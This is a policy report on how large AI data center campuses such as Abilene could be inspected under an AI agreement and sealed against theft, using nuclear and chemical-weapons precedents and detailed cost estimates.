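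A data center equivalent might treat a group of racks as the unit, a hall or building as the plant and the campus as the plant site. This works fairly well for separate buildings. Microsoft's campus at Abilene would presumably be a different plant site from Oracle's, even though the same developer built both. A colocation building fits badly because no company has operational control of all of it. The landlord runs the power and cooling, and each tenant runs its own computers.

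The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a state that suspects a violation request a challenge inspection of any site in another state, declared or not. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the requested perimeter to run at least 10 metres outside any building. If the same rule applied to data centers, a perimeter meant for one suspect cage would have to enclose the whole building, including the other tenants' space.

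Managed access is meant to protect those neighbours. The inspected state can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask for inspections to be limited to a certain number of buildings or rooms, which the inspectors choose. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is irrelevant to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* likewise lets a state protect its secrets only if it still demonstrates compliance.

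In a shared data hall, other tenants could cover their racks and let inspectors confirm that no unexpected cables led to them. Limits on access weaken the search. If the suspected tenant has hidden equipment in one of 20 cages and inspectors may enter only 5, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing the right one.

Managed access works much less well for the suspected tenant's own computers. A chemical inspector loses little when factory staff log off their screens, but in a data hall the computers are what the inspectors have come to check. Delay is also more harmful in a data hall. At an undeclared site, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before entering. Chemical traces can survive that long, but an operator could stop a computing job and delete its records well before then.

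Inspectors may log and search vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This compromise is sensible for tanks of chemicals, but a technician could carry chips out in a bag.

Nobody had requested a challenge inspection by 2006, when the bureau published its bulletin, and none appears to have taken place since. The rules were carefully written to balance access against secrecy, but there is no record of how well they work against a state that is hiding something.

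Under US law, the government asks the "owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge" for consent to inspect, and seeks a criminal warrant if it doesn't get it. The Department of Commerce's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* (2023) keep this rule. American courts have generally not let a landlord consent to a search of premises that a tenant has leased, so inspectors might need a separate consent or warrant for each cage.

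A verifier that relied on contracts alone would have no warrant to use if a tenant refused an inspection. If a building has ten tenants, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to an inspection of the whole building, the chance that all ten agree is only 35 per cent. An agreement between governments would therefore need domestic laws to support it, and one between companies would need inspection rights in every lease.

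### Three ways to treat shared buildings

An AI agreement could keep governed work (the work it restricts or monitors) out of shared buildings, require each governed tenant to take a whole hall, or allow seals on individual cages and racks.

| Rule | Cost | Confidentiality | Effect on smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governed work in shared buildings | Low for firms that already have whole buildings, high for those that must move | Best, since there are no neighbours | Worst |
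| A whole hall for each governed tenant | Walls, meters and possibly unused space | Good, though inspectors still pass through common areas | Moderate |
| Seals on cages or racks | Little extra space, but more seals and more inspection work | Weakest, since neighbours and inspectors work side by side | Mildest |

Excluding shared buildings would greatly simplify the verifier's work and barely affect the largest developers. A smaller firm might have to wait for a new building, and DC Byte estimates that the average time from the start of construction to live operation is about five and a half quarters. The rule would also make shared buildings an obvious place to cheat, so somebody would still have to check them. Landlords usually know how much power each tenant draws, and could report any tenant above a limit without revealing the others' figures.

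The extra cost of renting a whole hall depends on how much of it the tenant would have filled anyway. A 2 MW hall can power about 14 racks of the kind used at Abilene. A firm that needs four racks would pay for capacity for ten more, while a firm that needs 56, or 1 per cent of Abilene, would fill four halls. The requirement would therefore add very little cost if the agreement covers only large training runs, but if the agreement extends to a handful of racks, the requirement could push small companies to give up the work it covers or rent from their larger competitors.

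Sealing individual cages would spare small firms the expense of renting a whole hall. But cages have mesh walls and shared staff, so the seals would be poor evidence that a determined tenant had followed the rules. A stronger enclosure around the racks might eventually change this. For now, the better default is to use whole halls for governed work and rely on landlords' power reports to detect large users elsewhere in the building.

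The rule should restrict shared space, not leasing itself. A ban on leased buildings would exclude nearly everything Oracle and CoreWeave run, including the eight buildings at Abilene, which have no other tenants to disturb.

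## Have sites of this size been secured before?

Governments have secured sites as large as the Abilene campus, including some that could draw more electricity than it does. The published rules for secure facilities mostly cover single rooms and buildings, which is partly why these facilities seem small. The larger cases include the American plants that enriched uranium during the Cold War, a Japanese plant that separates plutonium, the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and the US government's own data centers. In all of them except the Japanese plant, the owner mainly had to satisfy itself or its own government that the site was secure.

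### The gaseous diffusion plants

Before it had centrifuges, the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium hexafluoride through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules crossed slightly more easily. Each pass enriched the gas so little that it had to go through well over a thousand stages. The compressors used enormous amounts of electricity and heated the gas, so the plants needed a great deal of cooling. The government built three plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio.

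These plants looked rather like AI campuses, with a few huge buildings full of repeated equipment, surrounded by switchyards and cooling towers. According to the Portsmouth Virtual Museum, Portsmouth enriched uranium from 1954 to 2001 on a site of 3,700 acres (15 square kilometres). Most of its buildings stood on about 4 square kilometres inside a perimeter road, an area slightly larger than the cleared land at Abilene.

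Portsmouth Virtual Museum's *X-533 Electrical Switchyard* describes two switchyards that together supplied up to 2,200 MW. One received power over four high-voltage lines and served a single process building, whose equipment needed an estimated 950 MW, about nine times the IT power of an Abilene building. Supplying that much power would take 48 of the 20 MW feeders assumed for Abilene.

Portsmouth's three process buildings covered about 30 acres each, or 0.36 square kilometres in total, almost exactly the footprint of Abilene's first eight buildings. Because there were only three, they had much less outer wall than Abilene's eight. If all three were square, they had about 4.2 km of outer wall, roughly half the length of a fence around the 4 square kilometres.

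The other two plants also reached gigawatt scale. The first diffusion building at Oak Ridge, K-25, was half a mile (800 metres) long and covered 44 acres. Later additions raised the Oak Ridge plant's demand above a gigawatt. *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Paducah had 1,812 stages in five buildings and consumed about 3,000 MW before it closed in 2013. The 3,000 MW is probably what the plant could draw at full capacity, not what it used in its last years.

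Portsmouth also released its heat outdoors. *Construction Begins*, from the Portsmouth Virtual Museum, describes cooling towers for each process building. A water treatment plant stood outside the perimeter road, so the operator did not try to enclose everything the site depended on within its inner boundary.

### Guarding a plant from its own workforce

The Department of Energy's engineering record of Portsmouth (2022) lists a guard headquarters, a security portal and two monitoring portals for "special nuclear material", the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. A monitoring portal checks people for radiation as they leave, so a worker carrying enriched uranium would probably set it off. Data centers have no equally good detector for a model's files.

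Besides fences and portals, the protection included background investigations, which the law required before people could see secret nuclear information. The FBI carried these out at first, but the workload strained the system, and in 1952 Congress moved most of them to the Civil Service Commission to relieve the FBI. Construction at Portsmouth started the same year and employed nearly 23,000 workers, more than three times the highest figure for Abilene.

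The government also limited what each person knew. Most workers at wartime Oak Ridge learned only their own task and did not know that the plant was making material for a bomb. Such secrecy is harder at an AI campus, where everybody knows what the computers are for, but an operator can still deny the technicians who replace failed parts any access to the models.

Oak Ridge's original boundary was far larger than that of any AI campus. The wartime reservation covered roughly 240 square kilometres and included a town whose population reached about 75,000. Residents needed badges to come and go. In March 1949, the government opened the town to the public and moved the guarded boundary back to the plants, because it no longer made sense to control access to schools and shops.

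Security at Oak Ridge failed at least once in a way that no fence could have prevented. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, came to the site in 1944 as a US Army conscript. His job monitoring radiation gave him a reason to visit many parts of it. The public learned of his work for Moscow only decades later. The guards and clearances may have kept out other spies, but nobody knows how many. Koval's access came with his job, as a data hall technician's would at an AI campus.

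These plants are good evidence that a state can control access to a multi-gigawatt industrial site for decades. A company would find this harder, because the government could requisition land, order investigations and prosecute people under laws written to protect nuclear secrets. The plants provide little evidence about verification, because the United States was hiding the process and the output from the Soviet Union and had no wish to prove to it how much uranium it had enriched. Foreign monitors came to Portsmouth in the 1990s, but only for narrow tasks, such as checking the dilution of surplus weapons uranium.

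### Rokkasho and the problem of measurement

Nuclear inspectors had to deal with size in the 1980s, when Japan decided to build a very large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. A reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and separates out the plutonium and uranium. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies that arrive, but once the fuel has dissolved they have to measure a liquid as it moves through pipes and tanks. The plant's design capacity is 800 tonnes of fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium (Japan Times, 2018).

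The IAEA had never inspected anything similar. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the agency's earlier experience at two smaller plants. The plant at Karlsruhe, Germany, handled about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and produced around 300 kg of plutonium, and the one at Tokai, Japan, handled about 100 tonnes.

Inspectors at such plants compare the plutonium that has entered with the plutonium that has left plus the amount still inside. The difference is almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes the goal at Rokkasho as detecting the loss of that amount within a month.

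An error of 1 per cent on 8 tonnes of plutonium is 80 kg, or ten times the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount needed for one bomb. At Karlsruhe, the same percentage error would have been 3 kg. Inspectors who were equally careful at both plants could therefore detect the loss of one significant quantity only at Karlsruhe.

A loss has to be well above the typical error before inspectors can detect it reliably. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the missing amount exceeds 1.65σ, they will get a false alarm in 5 per cent of balances where nothing is missing. A real loss then has to reach about 3.3σ before inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. With a σ of 80 kg, that is about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

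The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites political scientist Alan Kuperman, who says the IAEA admits it could not confidently detect a diversion of less than 246 kg at a plant of this kind. His figure is close enough to 260 kg that it probably comes from a similar calculation, based on a full-year balance without additional measures.

Inspectors can improve on this by drawing up balances more often, since less plutonium then passes through the plant between balances. The table assumes that the plant runs at a steady rate all year and that the error is always 1 per cent of throughput.

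| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | Error of 1% | Loss found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | about 260 kg |
| One month | 670 kg | 6.7 kg | about 22 kg |
| Ten days | 220 kg | 2.2 kg | about 7 kg |

The figures in the last row are too optimistic. Each balance also includes an estimate of the plutonium still inside the equipment, and the error in that estimate does not shrink when balances are more frequent. An instrument that always reads slightly low will miss the same percentage every time, so those errors add up over the year. A thief could also take the material slowly, 1 kg at a time. With 36 balances a year, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces about two false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one.

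### What the LASCAR forum recommended

The Large Scale Reprocessing (LASCAR) forum, mostly funded by the Japanese government, studied from 1988 to 1992 whether inspection could work on this scale. Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 experts from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA. According to *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*, the members held 19 sessions and concluded that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards at large reprocessing plants.

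LASCAR recommended giving inspectors the design early, drawing up material balances more often, using cameras and seals to avoid repeated measurements, and building an on-site laboratory. It also recommended collecting data by computer and, where space or money was short, letting inspectors use the operator's instruments once they could authenticate the readings.

The forum's conclusion was fair but somewhat too optimistic. Ehinger and Johnson write that some measures cost more and required more technology than the forum's members had expected. They add that everyone involved had always known that the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of a significant quantity at a commercial plant. The additional measures were meant to give inspectors other reasons to believe that the plant was operating as declared.

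Rokkasho eventually received a very large inspection system:

- Instruments follow the volume and movement of solutions in 92 tanks, according to Durst and colleagues.
- Inspectors take samples about every ten days. A separate system tracks the sample bottles and confirms that each sample comes from the right tank.
- The IAEA and Japan have run a laboratory on the site together since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, so most samples do not have to travel to Austria.
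- More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems send their data to a central computer.
- Inspectors are on the site at all times.

Public documents give much more detail about this equipment than about the number of working days needed to run it. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock requires three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year, and Rokkasho presumably needs more than one inspector at a time. The IAEA's project team had about 35 members in its final stage. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff for Japan's national inspection support body, including 30 inspectors and 40 chemical analysts, and an annual budget of $30 million. These staff cover the whole country, not just Rokkasho.

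### How well did it work?

Inspectors at Rokkasho had more time to prepare than they are likely to get at an AI campus. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a conference paper from the plant's operator and the French company Orano, dates the first discussions with the IAEA to 1988 and the start of safeguards to 31 March 2006.

The inspectors had 18 years, but Ehinger and Johnson explain that verifying every relevant part of the design was still impossible, so the IAEA checked some features completely and others at random. Inspectors relied on the operator's data for the least important tanks, but for the most important ones they watched three full rounds of calibration, in which staff added measured amounts of liquid and recorded the readings. Inspectors of an AI campus would need to set similar priorities and check a hall's fibres far more closely than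 its roof drains.

The inspectors found at least one serious problem during testing. In a tank essential to the first measurement of dissolved plutonium, air was collecting under the sheaths around the measuring tubes and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. Japanese engineers had already built an exact copy of the tank to study how it worked, so testing a replica evidently did not reveal every flaw.

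Sharing instruments turned out to be a false economy, because most of the installed systems originally had little or no protection against falsified data, and adding it later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible. The plant's operator is more positive about splitting the signal from its own equipment. It says this reduces installation and maintenance costs, but it also benefits from having less equipment in its plant. A verifier at an AI campus would face the same choice with power meters and cameras, and should probably pay for its own from the start.

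Ehinger and Johnson call for fewer cameras, because reviewing the recordings takes too much of inspectors' time even with better software. They consider trained inspectors on the site more valuable than any of the measuring systems. At Karlsruhe, inspectors could see what the plant was doing by glancing at the paper charts of 25 tanks. The IAEA had no independent proof that the charts were genuine, but an operator would have had to falsify several of them consistently to hide anything. A data center's operating records could be useful in the same way, although software could probably forge consistent digital logs more easily than a person could forge paper charts.

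Rokkasho is weaker evidence than the amount of equipment suggests, because the plant has not yet operated routinely at full capacity. Its owner first planned to finish it in 1997 and had postponed completion 24 times by 2018. In *Rokkasho Redux*, Suzuki puts the delay at more than 25 years and doubts a later target of 2024, which the owner also missed. Test runs with real fuel began in 2006, and a year later Durst and colleagues reported late sample results and unfinished data-analysis software. The inspectors might have fixed those problems since, but nobody knows how the system would perform with 8 tonnes of plutonium passing through the plant every year.

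### Would an AI campus have the same problem?

Inspectors can count chips, unlike dissolved plutonium, and a larger number makes the job longer without making each count less accurate.

Size becomes a problem again when a verifier tries to measure how much computing takes place. A 1 per cent error would hide 8 MW, or 56 racks, at Abilene and 20 MW at a campus with 2 GW of IT power. If an agreement prohibits secret training runs above a fixed size, such a run is harder to find at a larger campus, just as 8 kg of plutonium is harder to find at a larger plant.

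Measuring smaller areas helps too. If each of Abilene's 32 data halls has its own meter and uses an equal share of the power, a 1 per cent error is about 0.26 MW per hall, or less than two racks. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the campus is √32 × 0.26, or about 1.5 MW, instead of 8 MW. But if every meter has the same fault, the errors add up to the full 8 MW. A verifier would therefore want meters of more than one design and would have to test them separately.

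Durst and colleagues considered how to inspect an even larger plant, proposed for the United States, that would have processed 3,000 tonnes of fuel a year. They suggested replacing some routine checks with random, short-notice visits planned for the whole site instead of for each facility. The operator would have to declare its main activities in advance. The United States never built the plant, so the idea remains untested at that size, but it would suit a campus with many similar halls.

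### Y-12 made its secure area smaller

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge processes and stores enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. Its owner, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), recently decided that too much of the site was inside the high-security boundary. Weapons Complex Monitor, a trade publication, reported that this protected area covered 150 acres (0.61 square kilometres) and that the agency planned to remove about 70 acres, which would leave roughly 80 (0.32 square kilometres).

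One of the most heavily protected industrial areas in the United States is therefore now slightly smaller than the combined footprint of Abilene's first eight buildings, and less than a tenth the size of the whole campus. An agency with its own guard force and decades of practice evidently considered even 150 acres more than it needed, though this doesn't mean a larger area would be impossible to protect.

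NNSA reduced the protected area mainly because it contained old, contaminated buildings, and workers would have needed security clearances to demolish them there. NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) projects savings of $300 million to $500 million because crews without clearances can now do this work. NNSA's *NEPA 4834, rev 4, West End Protected Area Reduction (WEPAR) Project*, an environmental review, also mentions avoiding the upkeep of the old perimeter system.

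The new boundary cost $260 million, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12*. This covered a new entrance building, six new sections of the perimeter system, improvements to three existing sections and other upgrades. When work started in April 2021, the published figure was $160 million and the agency hoped to finish by July 2025. The main construction ended in February 2026. The agency had already postponed the project once, as Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor (2014) reported.

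If both areas were square, removing nearly half the area would shorten the perimeter by only 27 per cent, from about 3.1 km to 2.3 km. The savings on fences and sensors would therefore be proportionally smaller than the reduction in area. The larger benefit is that fewer people and buildings fall under the strict rules.

On an AI campus, a boundary that includes the construction site would also bring the builders under the strict rules. There is a strong argument for drawing the boundary tightly before the first hall opens, because moving it at Y-12 took almost five years of construction, during which the old boundary had to stay in use.

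A small boundary can still fail. In July 2012, before the reduction, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, but did not get inside. Sensors detected them, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had become used to false alarms and that a camera they needed had been out of service for months. Y-12 had the fences, sensors and armed guards that a campus owner would want to copy. Its weak points were maintenance and the guards' attention, which are both harder to keep up as a site grows.

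### Classified computing

The best-known classified data center is much smaller than an AI campus. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened its Utah Data Center in about 2014, after delays caused by electrical faults. Press reports and planning documents from the time give a power supply of 65 MW and a construction cost of at least $1.5 billion. The site has about a million square feet of buildings, but only about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres) is for computers. That computer space is a fifth of the area of one Abilene building, and the whole site's power supply is less than a twelfth of Abilene's IT power. The center is still in use, but the agency publishes very little about its current equipment.

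In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government and add nearly 1.3 GW of capacity. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) reports that Amazon provides its government services from dedicated facilities with rules on isolation from commercial projects and on employees' nationality.

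The 1.3 GW is Amazon's total for three government "regions", or groups of data centers, rather than for a single secret campus. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes one region for top secret data, one for secret data, and a third, GovCloud, for sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon's announcement doesn't divide the total among them, so the classified part could be only a few hundred megawatts if most of the new capacity goes to GovCloud, or close to a gigawatt if little of it does. The cost of security is also unknown, because Amazon hasn't separated it from the cost of buildings and computers in the $50 billion.

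Amazon intended to start construction in 2026. As of early October, it does not appear to have published how much it has built or whether any single classified site will approach Abilene's size. The plan shows that a large company considers government security requirements compatible with gigawatt-scale computing, at least when it spreads the capacity over several sites. It is not yet evidence that anyone has met those requirements at a single site of that size.

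If the classified part goes ahead, it would be the closest test so far of whether an owner can protect its secrets in very large data halls. A foreign verifier would learn very little from it, as with a SCIF.

### Who had to be convinced

Rokkasho is the only one of these sites where the operator had to accept a permanent outside verifier. It is also the only one where inspectors had to develop a new approach because the old methods didn't work at that size. The other owners dealt with size by hiring more guards, vetting more people, spreading out their computers or reducing the protected area. An AI company can copy many of these measures to protect its models, but Rokkasho is the only precedent for a verifier, and its electricity demand is far below a gigawatt.

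| Site | Size | Purpose | Who had to be convinced | Response to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth diffusion plant | Up to 2,200 MW; 15 km², with most buildings on 4 km² | Enrich uranium for weapons and later for power stations | The US government | Fences, guards, clearances and radiation checks at exits |
| Rokkasho reprocessing plant | Designed for 800 tonnes of fuel and about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year | Recover plutonium for reactor fuel | The IAEA, on behalf of other states | Frequent balances, continuous monitoring, resident inspectors and a laboratory on the site |
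| Y-12 protected area | About 0.61 km², reduced to 0.32 km² | Process and store weapons uranium | The US government | A smaller boundary with newer sensors |
| NSA Utah Data Center | About 65 MW | Store and process intelligence | The US government | Little public detail; computers fill only a tenth of the floor area |
| Amazon's government build-out | Nearly 1.3 GW planned across three regions | Computing for US agencies | The US government as customer | Dedicated facilities at several sites, separate from the commercial cloud |

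## What would sealing a campus cost?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the Abilene campus would cost $32 billion, including construction and computers. Sealing its eight buildings to roughly the SCIF standard and staffing the security arrangements for five years might add $1.7 billion to $5.5 billion, or 5 to 17 per cent. Sealing only the data halls would cost less, perhaps $0.9 billion to $3.5 billion. These totals combine prices from military offices, nuclear sites and IAEA inspections with many assumptions. They exclude delay, which could cost more than everything else combined.

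### Walls, doors and people to watch the builders

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives military budget planners a simple method for pricing a SCIF. They start with the price of an ordinary office building and add percentages for the room's size, the level of threat, radio shielding and location. In the Corps' example, a room of 7,500 square feet (700 square metres) in the United States adds 80 per cent ($1.5 million at 2012 prices) for construction, such as special walls and doors, and 90 per cent ($1.7 million) for security staff to watch the builders. The same room in a friendly foreign country costs nearly twice as much in total, mostly because of the security staff.

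For a very large SCIF in the United States, the Corps' construction percentages total 70 per cent without radio shielding and 140 per cent with it. The US Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) uses $503 per square foot for an office in a worked example, but warns that the figure may be out of date. It takes off 8 per cent for very large buildings, which leaves a base price of $463. The premium is $324 per square foot without shielding and $648 with it. Abilene's eight buildings have about 3.88 million square feet of floor space, so the construction premium would be $1.26 billion without shielding and $2.51 billion with it.

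The higher figure is probably closer for an owner worried about foreign intelligence services. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires radio shielding around every area with network access to protected models. It also calls for interlocking double doors at every entrance and prohibits windows unless a safety code requires one.

Both figures come from applying the Corps' method well beyond its intended use. The guidance expired in 2014, and its largest size class starts at 50,000 square feet, about a tenth of one Abilene building. If an Abilene building and the 7,500-square-foot room are both square, the building has an eighth as much wall per square foot of floor. Shielding also has to cover the roof and floor, which grow in proportion to floor space, so the unshielded figure is more likely to be an overestimate than the shielded one.

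The Corps' percentages for security staff give implausibly high costs at this size. For a large building in the lowest threat category, they come to 80 per cent of the office price, or $1.4 billion for Abilene. That would pay about 4,800 people $150,000 a year each to watch 7,000 builders for two years. The Corps also pairs its threat categories with "observation levels" of 9, 12.5 and 25 per cent. If these mean watchers per hundred builders, 7,000 builders need between 630 and 1,750 watchers. Over two years, 630 watchers at $150,000 a year each would cost $190 million and 1,750 at $200,000 would cost $700 million, which is a more believable range.

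With the watchers included, the premium is between $373 and $828 per square foot. Commercial prices are in a similar range. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives $350 to $1,000 per square foot, and Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives around $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. These prices are probably for a finished SCIF, not for what sealing adds to the price of an ordinary building, which is another reason to think the true premium is towards the lower end.

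### Sensors, guards, inspectors and repairs

Sensors would add to the building price. The standard prices in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) include the conduits and trays for an intrusion detection system, but not the system or its installation. At Abilene, putting a camera and an alarm at each of up to 780 openings large enough for a person, plus 30 cameras in each of the 32 data halls, would take about 2,500 devices. At an assumed installed price of $10,000 each, they would cost $25 million.

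Nuclear sites pay far more. Security Magazine reported that a $213 million project for sensors, alarms and barriers at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, was running $21 million to $25 million over budget, partly because the laboratory had to pay for extra security while the existing system wasn't working. The recent boundary at Y-12 cost $260 million, and POGO's *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades* gives an estimated completion cost of $300 million for an earlier round of upgrades there. A data hall doesn't need everything that surrounds weapons uranium, so $300 million is a reasonable high estimate.

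Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five full-time people. The low case adds 20 posts. The high case adds 60, which makes guards more likely to reach any building within five minutes, and also includes 100 escorts. Thiergart and colleagues would let only people vetted to the highest of their five levels enter the protected area unescorted, and would require two such people to be there at all times.

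The cost of inspection can be estimated from the IAEA's accounts. In older figures, the agency had a safeguards budget of €138.6 million plus €18.9 million in extra contributions, and its inspectors worked 13,612 days in the field. That is about €11,600 per day, or roughly $13,000, including the laboratories, equipment and office staff that support each visit. At that rate, keeping one inspector on duty at Abilene around the clock would take 1,095 shifts a year and cost about $14 million. A team of ten on site every day would cost about $47 million a year.

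Slower repairs cost money because the computers stand idle for longer. If three-quarters of Epoch AI's $32 billion figure is for computers and their networks, and this equipment lasts five years, it loses $4.8 billion of value a year. Divided among Abilene's 5,600 racks, that is about $98 per rack per hour. If technicians open each rack once a month, they would make about 190 repairs a day across the campus. If escorts, searches and seals add one hour to each repair, the idle time would cost about $7 million a year. A 12-hour delay, because crews have to wait for an inspector, would cost about $79 million a year.

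Even 12 extra hours a month would idle only 1.6 per cent of the computers on average. Epoch AI says AI data centers draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, so an operator might hardly notice the difference, except during a large training run in which one failed rack holds up thousands of others.

### The total

| Item | Low assumption | High assumption | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
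|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF-standard construction | 70% of $463 per square foot | 140%, with radio shielding | 1,260 | 2,510 |
| Watching the builders | 630 people, two years, $150,000 a year | 1,750 people, two years, $200,000 a year | 190 | 700 |
| Sensors and cameras | 2,500 devices at $10,000 | Cost of upgrades at a nuclear weapons plant | 25 | 300 |
| Design contingency | 5% of construction and sensors | 30% of construction and sensors | 65 | 840 |
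| Background checks | 1,300 people at $5,000 | 14,000 people at $10,000 | 7 | 140 |
| Guards and escorts, five years | 100 people at $100,000 a year | 400 people at $200,000 a year | 50 | 400 |
| Inspectors, five years | One on duty at all times | Ten on site every day | 70 | 240 |
| Slower repairs, five years | One extra hour per rack per month | 12 extra hours per rack per month | 33 | 395 |
| **Total** | | | **about 1,700** | **about 5,500** |

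The contingency rates come from the Department of Defense, which adds 5 per cent for a repeated standard design and 30 per cent for a unique one with extremely complex or innovative technology. Abilene's buildings are near copies of each other, so the high rate might apply to the first sealed building but probably not to the eighth. The numbers and pay of guards, the price of each device and the cost of background checks are assumptions, but doubling all three in the low case would add only about $80 million. Construction matters far more because it makes up about three-quarters of the low total and almost half of the high one.

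Sealing only the data halls would therefore save a lot. The state filings don't give separate floor areas for halls, power rooms and offices. If the halls take up half the floor, and the costs of construction and watching the builders also halve, the totals drop to about $0.9 billion and $3.5 billion, or 3 to 11 per cent of the campus cost. The saving could be smaller because each hall would need its own complete shell, whereas neighbouring halls inside one sealed building share a shell.

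These are large sums, but a company that can spend $32 billion on a campus could afford them. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard to counter operations with about 1,000 skilled people and budgets of up to $1 billion. An owner would spend more to seal one campus than the attacker spends on the whole operation, which is unattractive but defensible if the models are worth tens of billions.

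A company might still refuse to pay. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out in its proposal for a national programme to secure AI systems that a company bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages its models. A company that pays for strong security when its competitors don't also puts itself at a disadvantage, and a 5 per cent increase in capital cost is enough to matter in that kind of competition. IFP considers a highly secure AI data center unlikely without government support and asks for "tens of billions" to build government-owned ones, a sum that presumably includes the computers.

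### What a month of delay costs

Computers lose value whether or not anyone uses them, because newer chips replace them after a few years. The cost of an idle month depends mainly on how long the owner expects them to last. With $24 billion of equipment at Abilene and an even loss of value over its life:

| Useful life | Cost of one idle month |
|---|---|
| Three years | $667 million |
| Four years | $500 million |
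| Five years | $400 million |
| Six years | $333 million |

If the computers last five years, a little over three months of delay costs as much as the construction premium and sensors in the low case, and seven months costs as much as they do in the high case. An owner who filled the campus with computers and then waited a year for approval would lose $4.8 billion, nearly as much as the whole high estimate. SCIF accreditation can easily take a year. Interest at 8 per cent a year on $32 billion would add another $213 million a month.

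Most of this loss is avoidable. The search for hidden devices would take about four months per building. If the racks are already installed, each building loses about $50 million a month, so searching all eight would cost $1.6 billion. If inspectors search the halls before the racks arrive, only the buildings stand idle. Spreading the remaining $8 billion over 20 years puts that loss at about $33 million a month for the whole campus, or $130 million for four months. An operator that has to delay a hall should therefore delay delivery of its computers too.

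That is hard to do because power, chips and buildings seldom arrive when the owner expects, and a company that postpones a chip delivery may lose its place in the queue. The owner could use an unapproved hall for work that doesn't need protection, such as running older models for customers. This helps if the only aim is to prevent theft, but a verifier could hardly accept it, because an operator could break the agreement in the unapproved halls.

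Lost value is also an imperfect measure of the harm. It overstates the harm if the owner can use the chips for an extra month at the end of their life, though they would be much less competitive by then. It understates the harm if a rival finishes its model first, or if the owner expects to earn more from the computers than they cost, as it presumably does. For the leading developers, the understatement is probably larger, since they could accept several billion dollars in construction costs more readily than a six-month delay.

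### Inspecting 99 sites

Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, 19 times Abilene's. The comparison below assumes that each site has from one inspector on duty around the clock to ten on site every day. It scales the earlier Abilene counts of 6,500 to 8,900 seals and about 1,740 cameras by IT power.

| Resource | IAEA worldwide | 99 AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector days in the field each year | 14,302 | 108,000 to 361,000 |
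| Inspectors | A core group of about 275 | About 500 to 1,600 |
| Seals | About 26,000 verified in a year | 124,000 to 170,000 in each round |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | About 33,000 |
| Annual cost | About $180 million | $1.4 billion to $4.7 billion |

The figures for field days, seals and cameras come from the IAEA and describe 2023, while the cost figure comes from its older accounts. The size of the core group of inspectors is also the IAEA's own figure, but heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a count of 350 and puts the whole agency's budget at €384 million. One month of idle chips at Abilene would therefore cost roughly as much as the IAEA's entire annual budget.

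Even resident inspectors would cost little compared with the sites themselves. If every site cost as much per megawatt as Abilene, the 99 sites would have cost about $610 billion to build and equip. Keeping one inspector on duty at each site at all times would cost 0.2 per cent of that a year. But the verifier would need nearly twice as many inspectors as the IAEA has in its core group. They would also have to understand data centers, and the obvious candidates already work for the companies they would be inspecting.

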